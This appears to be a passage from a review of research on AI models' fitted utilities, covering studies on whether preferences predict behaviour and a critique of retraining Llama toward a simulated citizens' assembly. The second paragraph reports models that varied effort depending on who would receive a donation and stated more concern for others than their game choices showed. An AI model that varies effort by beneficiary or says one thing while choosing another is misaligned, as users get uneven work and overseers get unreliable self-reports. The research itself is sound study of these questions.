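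Zhou and Ackerman conclude that choices between outcomes do not by themselves show that a model has anything like a desire. That is fair, but their experiment doesn't show that the rankings are harmless. Training may have taught the models to write equally well whoever benefits, as an assistant should, while leaving biases that affect other decisions. A biased ranking could matter more when a model advises a charity on whom to help than when it writes an essay.

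Some evidence suggests that fitted utilities predict certain kinds of behaviour and not others, so researchers need to test each kind separately. According to Zhou and Ackerman, an earlier experiment by Katarina Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they did tasks. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that how long models persisted at a task, which is closer to a measure of effort, depended on who would receive the resulting donation. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers to direct questions suggested more concern for the other player's payoff and for the environment than their choices in strategic games did.

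### A simulated assembly's votes as the target

Mazeika and colleagues propose replacing a model's utilities with those of a citizens' assembly, a group of people chosen by lot to represent the public. In a first test with a simulated assembly, they had Llama 3.3 70B play six Americans for each of 12,746 pairs of outcomes, with ages, occupations, incomes and other details drawn from census data. Each citizen voted for one outcome in the pair.

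The researchers then retrained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 80% of the pairs. If $p$ is the share of the six votes that went to the first outcome, and $P$ is the probability that the retrained model chooses it, the loss for that pair is

$$-p\ln P - (1-p)\ln(1-P).$$

This is smallest when $P = p$. The target is therefore a preference share, although the researchers describe the method as rewriting utilities. A second loss term kept the model's internal activity close to its original state to preserve its other abilities.

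On the remaining pairs, the retrained model agreed with the assembly's majority 90.6% of the time, up from 73.2%. In open-ended questions, it chose the outcome with the highest utility 30.0% of the time, down from 36.6%. It also moved away from the tight cluster of other language models on a map of political views, and Mazeika and colleagues interpret this shift as a reduction in political bias.

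The test shows that retraining can change a model's choices and that the change carries over to new pairs. The evidence about political bias is weaker. Llama 3.3 70B produced both the target and the simulated politicians on the map. The instructions also told simulated Democrats not to "assume far left ideologies" and simulated Republicans not to "assume moderate ideologies", which would tend to move the average to the right. Mazeika and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept.

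A real citizens' assembly hears evidence and deliberates before deciding, whereas the simulated citizens only voted. Six votes also give only a rough estimate of a population's preference. If 60% of the population would choose an outcome, six random citizens give it a majority 54% of the time, split evenly 28% of the time, and favour the other outcome 18% of the time. Training on thousands of related pairs can average out some of this noise.

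Even with a large assembly of real people, the method would treat agreement as strength of preference, as a reward model does. If everyone slightly prefers one outcome, the model learns to choose it every time, and a Thurstonian fit to its answers shows a very large utility gap even though each person's preference is slight.

How the retrained model handles a split vote depends on how engineers select its answers, a setting unrelated to the assembly. If they sample answers in proportion to their probabilities, the model follows a two-thirds majority two thirds of the time. If they always take the most probable answer, it follows the majority every time. The researchers train the model to match the vote shares but measure its accuracy against the majority, so their test doesn't establish whether the assembly is supposed to want answers that match the shares or answers that always follow the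 majority.
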